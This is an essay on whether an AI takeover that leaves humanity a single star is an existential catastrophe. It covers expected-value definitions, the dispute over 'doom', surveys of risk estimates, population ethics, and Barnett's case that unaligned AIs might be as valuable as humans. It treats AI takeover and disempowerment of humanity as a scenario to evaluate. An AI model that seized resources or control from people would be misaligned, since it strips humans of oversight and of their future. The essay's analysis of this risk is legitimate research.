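An event can lower expected value only if people had expected something better. To see how much this matters, suppose there are only two possible futures. In one, humanity gets the whole cosmic endowment, which has a value of 1. In the other, it gets one star, which has a value of *v*. Extinction has a value of 0. If the one-star future had a probability of *q* beforehand, the expected value was (1 − *q*) + *qv*. Once the AIs take over it is *v*, so the fraction lost is

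(1 − *q*)(1 − *v*) / [(1 − *q*) + *qv*].

| Value of the one-star future | Loss if *q* was 50% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its matter | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% of the best future | 98% | 91% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% of the best future | 82% | 47% | 15% | 1% |

Someone may think the one-star future has a tenth of the value of the best one. If they were already 98% sure that it would happen, the expected value of the future falls by only 15% when it does, so for them the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, even at the 50% threshold. If they had thought the odds were even, the expected value falls by 82%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. People who agree about how good the future is can therefore disagree about whether it is a catastrophe, just because some were more pessimistic beforehand.

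Greaves makes this point in general terms, arguing that a bad outcome already close to certain is the status quo, and that escaping it would be a eucatastrophe. But if the one-star future is nearly worthless, the bad outcome has to be very close to certain for this to apply. In the first row, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting everything accounts for almost all the expected value, so losing that chance is still a catastrophe. Pessimism therefore changes the classification mainly for people who think life around one star achieves a substantial part of what is worth having.

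The one-star future could even be a eucatastrophe. If people had put the probability of extinction at 95% and of the one-star future at 5%, reaching the one-star future would multiply the expected value of the future by twenty.

A related difficulty is that once everybody knows the takeover has happened, their expectations already account for it, so it no longer changes the expected value of anything. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes. One solution is to judge an event by the probabilities people had before it happened, which works well enough if the AIs seized power at a definite time. Greaves also wants to avoid counting the discovery of a catastrophe as a catastrophe. If humans learned after a century that the AIs would never share, their expectations would collapse, but the discovery wouldn't have caused the loss. She therefore asks what difference an event would make,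 rather than what people would conclude from it.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to date as a catastrophe. Suppose humans lose influence in ten steps, each of which destroys a fifth of the remaining expected value. About 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the original expected value is left, but no single step destroys half. Greaves discusses a version of the definition that could cover this case. It compares the objective chances at any two times, so the catastrophe could be everything that happened between, say, 2030 and 2080. She slightly prefers probabilities based on the evidence people have, because it is unclear which science's "objective chances" the definition should use. Convergence Analysis also thinks the term "existential catastrophe" should cover slow declines in which nobody notices a disaster.

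Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to talk about events rather than non-events, which partly explains why people disagree about whether leaving galaxies unclaimed is a catastrophe. On Bostrom's definition, we compare the outcome with the most optimistic future we could reach, so failing to reach it is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks humans were never likely to settle the universe will see only a missed eucatastrophe. That view is harder to hold if AIs take the galaxies and then prevent humans from leaving than if humanity simply stays at home, because the AIs' takeover is an event with an identifiable cause.

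### The dispute over "doom"

Nesov argues that a 20% chance of doom is compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe, because many people don't count an outcome as "doom" if humanity survives but is disempowered. Permanent disempowerment would account for the other 70 to 78 percentage points.

He thinks this lets people defend a modest claim while giving the impression of a bolder one. It is much easier to argue that AI probably won't kill everyone than that humanity will probably keep most of its future. For example, a company could say the chance of doom is low while its staff expect AIs to end up with nearly all of the universe. Conversely, someone could announce a 95% chance of doom and be understood to mean that everyone will die, while privately putting the chance of extinction at only 50%.

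The argument works only if "doom" excludes disempowerment. One commenter said he had always taken the probability of doom to mean the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, in which case it can't be 20% while the other figure is 90%. Another thought "doom" could cover a disaster that killed a tenth of the population, which would make it broader than existential catastrophe in some ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that people use "doom" variously to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the press, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) discusses people's "p(doom)", their estimated probability of doom, alongside the prospect of AI killing humans.

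The most persistent objection to Nesov was about the word "existential". An existential war for a country is one that might destroy it, and a politician who used the word for a war that would only slow the country's later growth would seem dishonest. On this view, Bostrom chose a bad name, and most people who now use it mean extinction.

Nesov replies that we already have a word for extinction. He wants to keep Bostrom's meaning precisely because so few people think about the distant future when they make decisions that could determine it. He also argues that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on the speaker's forecast. Someone who thinks disempowerment is very unlikely may see no need for a term that covers it, but still has to talk to people who think it is the most likely outcome.

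Greaves has some sympathy with the objection, but thinks it shows at most that we need a different name for the broader concept. She suggests the current name could still make sense if what is at stake is the existence of a flourishing future. That seems a bit strained, and the critics are probably right about ordinary English. A reader who takes "existential catastrophe" to mean that everyone dies will misjudge a future in which everyone lives for centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. Nesov would go further and have people state their views on permanent disempowerment separately.

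### What people say when asked

In December 2025, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from mass suffering, through extinction and several kinds of AI takeover, to a world where everyone gains but inequality grows. In one option, which closely resembled the one-star future, AI takes control without bloodshed and gently prevents humans from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. One participant who did count it said that it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

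The poll shows that people disagree about how to use the word even on a forum whose readers think about these questions unusually often. Its 21 respondents were volunteers from that forum, so the results don't show how most people use it. The median probability was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one, though only 12 people answered the first question and between five and seven answered the later ones. Someone who gave both median answers could report a 15% or a 30% chance of doom, depending on the definition.

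A larger survey in February 2026 combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. Before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

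The respondents' comments show that they weren't all answering the same question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans would have on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third counted only futures that preserved few or no human values, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of them. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our lives even today. Several of these respondents might or might not count the one-star future as disempowerment.

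The group was also far from a random sample. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already think the risk is serious, and those who declined to share their answers may have had different views. One critic guessed that the invited group represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts collected answers from a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It randomly assigned each researcher one of three similar questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

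The basic version went to 1,321 people, whose median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean as 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the average up. Another 655 people were asked about the next hundred years, and their median was also 5%. The remaining 661 were asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. The higher median suggests that small changes in wording affect the answers, and that the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

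Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the way AI Impacts frames these questions. Others have worried that people who fear AI were more likely to take part, since only 15% of the researchers contacted did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI didn't produce the headline figure, but it doesn't show what respondents took "disempowerment" to mean. The word "similarly" may have led some respondents to think only of futures about as terrible as extinction, which would exclude a comfortable life around one star.

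In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI within a hundred years, but people often repeat the result as if the question covered only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, cites the mean answer of 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk" over that period.

We also can't find the probability of disempowerment alone by subtraction. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues that covered only extinction. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Subtracting 3% from 5% doesn't show that AI researchers give disempowerment a 2% chance, because the two studies differed in who was asked, when, and about what period. Even if the studies had matched, the difference between the medians wouldn't necessarily be the median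 estimate for disempowerment.

More recent results also don't separate extinction from disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, and the new wording asked them to imagine "unimpeded" AI development, so the figure isn't evidence that researchers have become ten times more worried. AI Impacts said in October 2025 that results from its 2024 survey were coming soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. They could want that because they fear extinction, disempowerment,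 or something else.

Two people can both answer 25% to a question that combines extinction with permanent loss of influence, even if one puts the chance of extinction at 24% and the other at 1%. If both think a comfortable life around one star would be fine, the first is worried about a disaster and the second is hardly worried. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask separately about extinction, survival with a stated share of the universe, and whether the respondent would consider that survival a catastrophe.

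## Whether the people who never live count as a loss

If AIs take the rest of the universe and leave humanity one star, the people who never live may far outnumber those who live around that star. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the outcome worse. People who think life around one star would be fine are usually thinking of those who would live there.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because civilisation could go on for another billion years if anyone survived. Bostrom quotes the passage in his 2013 paper. The one-star future separates the two kinds of loss in Parfit's example, because nobody has to die but nearly all the people who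 could have come later never exist.

To judge that loss by itself, we can assume the AIs' civilisation has no value, good or bad. The futures we compare then differ only in their human population.

### How many people there could be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed 10¹³ stars with ten billion people around each, which makes 10²³ people. For people who run as software, he estimated that one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ people and the supercluster 10³⁸. He concluded that every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives. If he counted only biological people, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

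The larger figure depends on simulated people having experiences like ours and on engineers being able to build planet-sized computers, which so far exist only as proposals. The smaller one requires that an average star could support more people than now live on Earth. Both depend on somebody wanting to create so many people. Bostrom set aside an even higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because no known technology comes close to it. His star count is low, though, since the Virgo cluster alone, only part of the supercluster, would have about ten times as many. He thinks the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

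Counting the missing lives as a loss also assumes that the lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live. Bostrom was writing about the value lost through delay, but people now mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the value lost by failing to expand or expanding badly, according to the forum entry *Astronomical waste*.

Ten billion people around each of the 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars would make 4 × 10³⁰ people alive at once. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or at least 10⁵⁴ years of life for minds running on computers.

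Technology affects these totals as much as territory does. By feeding the Sun into a black hole, eight billion people using power at today's rate could get about 2 × 10³⁵ years of life in total, some twenty times Bostrom's lower bound for biological people everywhere. The same method would work at every other star, so it doesn't change the proportion humanity loses, but the absolute number matters if each additional life adds less value than the last.

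### Adding lives up

In three hypothetical futures, humanity holds a billionth of the cosmic endowment, a tenth of it, or all of it. Everyone across all three has an equally good life. Ten billion people live around each star, each of them living until the star's resources run out, and nobody is born after them. The three populations are 4 × 10²¹, 4 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰. Even the smallest is 500 billion times today's population.

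*Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the main theories, gives a formula for each. Let *n* be the number of people who ever live and *w* their average lifetime welfare, where a life with welfare below zero isn't worth living.

On the total view, the value of a future is *nw*, the number of people times their average welfare. Since *w* is the same in all three futures, value is proportional to humanity's share of the universe. Humanity loses 90% of the value it could have had if it keeps a tenth of the universe, and all but a billionth if it keeps a billionth. The view is appealing because if one happy life is good, two are presumably better.

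The total view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, there is a larger one that is better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Suppose that in one future people occupy a billionth of the universe and each have a welfare of a million, while in another they fill the whole universe and each have a welfare of 1. On the total view, the second future is a thousand times better. Someone who finds that absurd may doubt that the number of missing people should matter so much. Others, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, have argued that we should distrust our intuition about such cases. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for any theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal, not only for those on which welfare is all that matters.

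On the average view, the value of a future is just *w*, so humanity loses nothing in any of the three. The average covers everyone who has ever lived, including roughly 100 billion people in the past, most of whom had harder lives than ours. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that more generations at today's standard of living would therefore raise the average. But even the smallest of the three populations has 40 billion people for every person in the past, so a larger population would raise the average very little.

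Few philosophers accept the average view, because it can rank adding a tormented person above adding happy ones, which Greaves calls the Sadistic Conclusion. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average less than adding five people at 50, all of whom are glad to be alive.

The average view may also count the missing lives as a loss. Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* relies on a background population that our choices don't affect, such as aliens beyond our reach. If *N* beings already live with an average welfare of *b*, adding *n* humans at *w* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is almost exactly proportional to *n*. So if the universe outside our reach contains vastly more than 4 × 10³⁰ beings, filling the whole cosmic endowment with humans would matter about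 a billion times as much on the average view as filling a billionth of it. If the aliens were happier than the humans would be, adding the humans would lower the average, and the average view would count losing the galaxies as an improvement.

### Raising the bar, or counting extra lives for less

John Broome and others have defended a change to the total view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it. They subtract a fixed amount, the critical level α, from each person's welfare before adding up, so the value is *n*(*w* − α). Adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above α. If the humans in the three futures are above that level, the values of the futures are in the same proportions as on the total view. If their lives are worth living but below it, each of them makes the world worse, and the future in which humans fill the universe is the worst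 of the three.

A good level is hard to choose. If α is low, a huge population with lives barely above it can still outrank a smaller one in bliss. If α is high, the Sadistic Conclusion returns in a severe form. With α at 20, for example, adding thirteen people at a welfare of 10 makes the world worse by 130, while adding one person at −100 makes it worse by only 120.

Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng described views on which each extra person adds less value than the one before. On these views, total value is *w* times *g*(*n*), where *w* is average wellbeing, *n* is the population, and *g* rises with *n* but levels off at a ceiling. A simple choice is *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is the population at which *g* reaches half its ceiling.

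The size of the loss then depends almost entirely on *k*. If *k* is ten trillion people, humanity loses almost nothing by having only a billionth of the universe. If *k* is 4 × 10²¹, a billionth provides half the value of the whole universe. If *k* is 4 × 10²⁹, it provides about a hundred-millionth. Someone who values variety might choose a low *k*, since a trillion people could perhaps live most of the kinds of life worth living. But Bostrom notes that his argument requires only that some significant part of value keep increasing with the number of people, even if another part, such as diversity, levels off.

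These views behave most like the average view when populations are large, so they also lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. Theodore Sider showed that the value of adding happy people could level off in a theory that avoids this conclusion. He ranked happy people from best off to worst off and gave each a smaller weight than the one before. But on his theory, moving welfare from someone at 100 to someone at 20 makes the world worse, even if both end up at 60. Sider offered the theory only to show that it was possible, and did not endorse it.

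### If only existing people count

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On a person-affecting view like this, the absence of humans from other galaxies makes no one worse off. The simplest version, presentism, counts only people who are alive when the choice is made. It implies that nothing is lost if today's eight billion people have the same lives in all three futures.

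Broome showed how hard it is to make this neutrality precise. Suppose adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding someone with a welfare of 5 would be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same person with a welfare of 100. The two additions would therefore be equally good, but the second is plainly better. Presentism avoids this contradiction by ignoring future people, but it implies that if everyone born around humanity's star after this century lived in torment, that would be no worse than if they lived in bliss.

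Another version, actualism, counts only the people who actually come to exist. On this view, a universe full of happy humans would be very good if it happened but is no loss if it doesn't, so the ranking depends on which future comes about. David Heyd and Ralf Bader have defended views on which many populations can't be ranked against each other. Losing the galaxies would then be neither better nor worse than keeping them, nor equally good. This seems too evasive, because people who hold such views also struggle to explain why a large population in bliss is better than a slightly different one in misery.

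Living people might gain enormously from a larger share, though the discussion so far assumes they would gain nothing. Bostrom first considers the case where no living person survives long enough to use the resources of space. Extinction would then take perhaps forty years from each of us, which is terrible but comparable to other great human problems. If people could stop ageing and expand their minds, each might stand to lose billions of years of experience. Bostrom argued in 2003 that nobody could confidently put the chance of this below 1%, and that a 1% chance of such a large benefit could still have astronomical expected value.

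People in the one-star future already have very long lives, so their loss depends on how much more matter would benefit them. A billionth of the universe is 50 stars for each person now alive. A tenth is five billion stars each, and the whole is 50 billion, or half a galaxy each. If a person's welfare stops improving once they have one star, they lose nothing at any of these shares. If every tenfold increase over today's power use per person adds the same benefit, 50 stars provide about 74% of the benefit of half a galaxy, and five billion stars provide about 97%. But if welfare grows in proportion to resources, a person with 50 stars has only a billionth of the welfare they could have had, the same fraction as on the total view.

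Bostrom leaves this open. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people with far less money, but money can't yet buy him a larger mind or another thousand years of life. Nesov suggests that people find disempowerment acceptable because they think as mortals who will never see the distant future. Someone who expects to live for trillions of years and become superintelligent has a personal stake in that future. So a person-affecting view makes the loss small only if there is a limit to how much one person can benefit from cosmic resources.

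The table gives the value of each future as a fraction of what humanity would have with the whole universe.

| View | A billionth | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average, with no large background population | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical level, lives above α | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Critical level, lives below α | −10⁻⁹ | −0.1 | −1 (a bad outcome) |
| Levelling off, *k* = 10¹³ | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 |
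| Levelling off, *k* = 4 × 10²¹ | 0.5 | almost 1 | 1 |
| Levelling off, *k* = 4 × 10²⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.55 | 1 |
| Person-affecting, one star is enough for anyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person-affecting, each tenfold increase helps equally | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Person-affecting, welfare proportional to resources | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 1 |

Each of these views has a serious flaw. Parfit hoped someone would find one that doesn't, which he called "Theory X". Since then, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no theory can satisfy certain short lists of conditions, each of which seems hard to deny. Every list includes avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, so a person who accepts that conclusion can reject a condition in every proof. Greaves thinks that choosing a theory comes down to which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

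### Growth inside a fixed holding

People with a fixed amount of matter have to choose between supporting more people and giving each person more. A star can support eight trillion people for only a thousandth as long as it can support eight billion. If everyone's mind grew until it used a million times as much power, the star could support them for only a millionth as long. On the total view, it may be best to divide the star among as many good lives as possible, but the people already living there might prefer to have few children and keep expanding their own minds.

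They would face this choice almost immediately if their population grew. At 1% growth a year, eight billion people would become ten billion, the number Bostrom supposes could live around one star, in 22 years. If they lived as software, the limit would be 10²⁵ people, but they would reach it in about 3,500 years.

A larger share of the universe would not postpone the limit by much. At the same growth rate, and with ten billion people per star, humans would fill a billionth of the universe in about 2,700 years and all of it in about 4,800. The difference is ln(10⁹)/ln(1.01), or about 2,100 years. This makes losing the galaxies look almost trivial, as if humanity had lost only two thousand years of growth.

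The calculation leaves out travel. After 4,800 years, settlers moving at the speed of light would be 4,800 light years away, still well inside the Milky Way. They would need billions of years to reach the furthest galaxies. If settlement spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it covers after *t* years is proportional to *t*³, so it grows by about 3/*t* each year. This falls below 1% after 300 years, whatever the speed. From then on, a population still growing at 1% a year would get more crowded every year, even if people owned everything.

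Humanity would therefore have to limit births even with a large share of the cosmos, though a large share would let many more people live in the end. The limit could still matter on a person-affecting view, because some people alive today would want children and grandchildren, and around one star they might soon have to stop.

### Would humans have filled the universe?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who accepts the total view for the sake of argument, thinks the usual population numbers are far too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he objects that they are based on how many people a region could hold, when the relevant number is how many would live there.

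Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. For decades, women in most rich countries have had too few children to keep the population steady. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if current trends continue. Groups with large families might reverse the decline in birth rates, but their own rates are falling too, and their children often don't share their enthusiasm for large families. Better technology might make parenthood easier, but washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline.

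If these projections were right, humanity would lose very little by living around one star. Thirty billion people would fit there in three generations of ten billion, and the AIs would be taking galaxies that humans would never have filled. But the projections describe people who age, die and bear children much as we do, and superintelligence could change all of that. Thorstad leaves digital people out of his demographic estimates, and says digital populations designed to value expansion may be much more likely than humans to approach the maximum. Some of these populations might count as part of humanity's future.

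He also considers a more optimistic case, in which people settle every star they can. He assumes that a new colony takes a thousand years to become crowded enough to send settlers to the next star, about five light years away, so settlement spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light. The matter within reach grows roughly with the cube of the speed, so these settlers would get only about an eight-millionth of what light could reach, even with no AIs in the way. Leaving them a billionth of the universe would then reduce their population by a factor of about 125, which is still a large loss but far less than a factor of a billion. This estimate assumes that colonists move on only when home gets crowded. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a few enthusiasts with fast probes could reach much more.

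Thorstad's other objection is that humanity might not survive long enough to make much use of the universe. By one estimate, 10³⁶ people could live in the Milky Way over its whole future. With a 20% chance of extinction each century, the expected number falls to about 4 × 10²⁵, and with a 1% chance to about 10²⁷, because humanity would probably die out after a small fraction of the time available.

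Thorstad models only extinction, so he doesn't compare these futures with disempowerment. The comparison could favour the one-star future. If AIs kept humans safe until their star's fuel ran out, the star could support about 2 × 10³³ century-long lives. A human civilisation that had already settled everything, with 4 × 10³⁰ people and a 20% chance of extinction each century, could expect 1.6 × 10³¹ more such lives, less than a hundredth as many. However, it is hard to imagine a disaster that could keep threatening billions of separate galaxies at once. High background risk is a better reason to doubt that humans would settle the universe than to doubt that they would last once they had.

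### Can so many missing lives outweigh anything?

Some philosophers reject adding up different people's losses. Thorstad mentions Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen among those who have examined this challenge. On an anti-aggregative view, we compare what is at stake for one person with what is at stake for another, and many small claims don't add up to a large one. For example, no number of mild headaches would justify letting someone die. But each missing person in the AIs' galaxies would have had a whole life, which isn't a small thing. A critic of aggregation therefore also has to explain why these lives don't add up. Perhaps people who never exist have no claims, but then the argument depends on a person-affecting view.

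A more common response is that humanity would have plenty anyway. One of Nesov's readers wrote in 2026 that it wouldn't be a tragic loss of human potential if aliens used 90% of the galaxy and humans flourished in the other 10%, even if ten times as many happy people could have lived. The reader gave less weight to creating happy people than to guarantees for those who already exist. Many people who don't call themselves person-affecting theorists probably feel the same way. The total view's answer is awkward, since it counts the missing 90% as a loss nine times larger than everything the humans have. Someone could agree with the reader about a tenth of the galaxy and still object to a share so small that people had to ration children or stop growing.

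### What people prefer in experiments

The best evidence on ordinary intuitions comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine online experiments with 5,776 people in total, recruited mainly in the United States.

In one of these experiments, researchers asked people to imagine two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. They told participants to assume that there were several Earth-like planets with no shortages or overpopulation, and excluded those who didn't accept this. Of the 789 participants whose answers they analysed, about half judged civilisations in which everyone was happy. They rated their preference for which civilisation should come into existence from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

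| Choice between happy civilisations | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 |

People preferred the larger of two populations when both were small, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their median answer for the ideal size was 1.5 million, though the paper's discussion gives 1 million. If people apply this preference to the universe, ten billion humans around one star are already too many, and it is no loss if a further 10³⁰ never live.

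That would be reading too much into it. Participants could assume that other humans lived elsewhere, and some said they worried about crowding despite the instructions. People are also bad at responding to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people offered about the same amount of money to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another of their experiments, only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 had the same total happiness as 6,000 people at 40.

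The answers don't support neutrality about making happy people either. In another experiment, 369 people rated whether adding a person made a world better or worse, with 4 meaning neither. Adding a very happy person to an empty world averaged 5.64, and adding one to a world of ten billion people with neutral lives averaged 4.74. Participants thought adding a happy person was good, but less so when many people already existed. This is closest to the views on which value levels off as the population grows.

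Participants also cared a lot about quality. They preferred 1,000 people at a happiness of 100 to a billion people at 50, but they chose 100,000 people at 90 over the same thousand. Participants who were told to think hard instead of following their first reaction gave answers closer to the total view. Reflection might correct a mistake, or people might just do more arithmetic when asked to think.

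An earlier study by Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, came closer to addressing an enormous future. Spears asked people to compare a population of ten billion with one of "many more". If everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better, compared with 35% if the lives were merely good.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts assess the 2022 paper. David Reinstein, who summarised their reviews, called it a strong start but wanted follow-up work before anyone drew confident conclusions about what people in general believe. One reviewer suspected that people's neutrality about new happy lives would depend on the other options on offer. The experiments did not include a choice between a universe full of humans and one where humans live around a single star.

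### Deciding without knowing which view is right

It matters here which population theory is correct, because one theory implies that nothing is lost and another that all but a billionth of the possible value is lost. Budolfson and Spears argue that rival theories agree about public policy more often than people realise, but that is little help when the theories differ this much.

Greaves and Ord consider someone who treats uncertainty about which view is right like uncertainty about facts. For each option, this person multiplies its value on each view by the probability they give that view, then adds up the results. When billions of billions of lives are at stake, the total view can determine which option ranks highest even if the person thinks that view is almost certainly false.

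Suppose, for instance, that humanity could secure the whole universe only if all eight billion people now alive gave up everything good in their lives. A presentist would see the loss of eight billion lives' worth of welfare and no gain. On the total view, that loss is tiny compared with the gain of 4 × 10³⁰ new lives. If a good life counts the same on both views, someone who is 99% sure of presentism and gives the total view 1% should still favour the sacrifice, because the expected gain is about 5 × 10¹⁸ times the loss. They should favour it even if they give the total view only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right.

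The case for a larger human share is even easier to make when getting it requires no sacrifice. People who hold the average view or presentism are indifferent to a larger share if everyone's life stays equally good, so giving the total view any probability above zero is enough to favor the larger share.

Critical-level views complicate this because, under them, large populations also matter enormously. If most people's lives would fall below the critical level, filling the universe with them would be extremely bad. Someone unsure where the level lies therefore has to weigh a possible astronomical gain against a possible astronomical loss. Greaves and Ord conclude that a view of this kind, though not necessarily the total view, comes to dominate as populations grow.

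The result also depends on how we compare units of value across theories. Suppose we instead score extinction at 0 and a human-filled universe at 1 on every theory. Someone who gives the total view a 30% chance, and thinks nothing is lost on the other views, would then score a future in which humans fill only a billionth of the universe at about 0.7. That 30% loss falls short of the 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe. If a good life counts the same on every theory, the same person would regard that future as an almost total loss. Scoring every theory from 0 to 1 stops the total view from dominating just because it assigns larger values, but Greaves and Ord note that this works only if value has an upper and a lower limit, and on the total view it has neither.

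They have some sympathy with readers who think this shows that weighing theories by probability is a mistake. The obvious alternative is to follow only the theory that seems most likely. But someone choosing between the total view and the average view would then judge the one-star future to be no loss at 49% confidence in the total view and an almost total loss at 51%.

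## Whether the AI civilisation could make up for the loss

If AIs filled their galaxies with good lives, the future as a whole might be no worse than if humans had kept everything. The comparisons of population sizes left out this possibility because they assumed that the AIs' civilisation was worth nothing.

Suppose that value adds up across resources. A unit of resources produces an average value of *H* if the future of humanity guides its use, and *A* if AIs outside that future do. When humanity's share is *s*, the average value of a unit is *sH* + (1 − *s*)*A*. Under full human control it would be *H*, so the loss per unit is

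*H* − [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*A*] = (1 − *s*)(*H* − *A*).

If *s* is close to 1, the loss is usually small. If humans have one star out of 4 × 10²⁰, 1 − *s* is practically 1, so the loss is practically *H* − *A*. Giving humans a million stars instead would reduce the loss by a few parts in a thousand trillion, while raising *A* by 1% of *H* would reduce it by 1% of *H*.

| Value of *A* | Loss, as a share of *H* | The one-star future |
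|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | only the humans' star has any value |
| *H*/2 | 50% | half as good as human control |
| *H* | none | as good as human control, whatever humanity's share |
| 2*H* | −100%, a gain | twice as good as human control |
| −*H*/10 | 110% | worse than an empty universe |

If a catastrophe means losing 90% of the value, the one-star future is a catastrophe when *A* is below a tenth of *H*. If it means losing half, the cut-off is *H*/2. Even a slightly negative *A* would cancel out all the good the humans enjoy, because that takes only one AI star as miserable as the humans' star is happy.

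Nobody knows what the AIs would do, so *A* has to be an average over the possibilities. If their civilisation is equally likely to be worth *H* or nothing, *A* is *H*/2. Misery can be more intense than happiness, so the possibilities could also include −10*H*. A one-in-twenty chance of that, with the remaining probability split evenly between *H* and nothing, would bring *A* slightly below zero.

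### Would AIs do any worse than humans?

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to expect *A* to be lower than *H*. Unaligned AIs, by definition, don't share human preferences, but utilitarians care whether minds have good experiences or get what they want, not whether those wants are human. Even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips could be conscious and enjoy making them, and its desire would be no more arbitrary than a person's longing for a luxury watch.

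Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way. He also expects unaligned AIs to pick up human moral concepts, because developers train them largely on human writing.

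Barnett is also unenthusiastic about *H*. Few people want to fill the universe with happy minds. Humans create other conscious creatures mostly for food, and many people would rather preserve a wild habitat than build data centres for happy AIs on it. He expects people who owned galaxies to spend most of their wealth on themselves. They would use conscious or non-conscious AI workers depending on which were cheaper, as AIs would if they were in charge.

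In a reply to Barnett's essay, Ryan Greenblatt objected that most of the value would come from deliberate efforts to create it. Minds designed to have wonderful lives could contain far more value per computer than workers who happened to enjoy their jobs. Suppose they contain a thousand times as much. If humans devoted 1% of their galaxies to such minds and AIs devoted none, *H* would be about eleven times *A*, and the loss would be 91%. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons produces as much happiness as one that makes somebody else blissful. That is true, but Greenblatt pointed out that selfish beings have little reason to create many others. He also suspects that current training methods produce AIs that care about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences.

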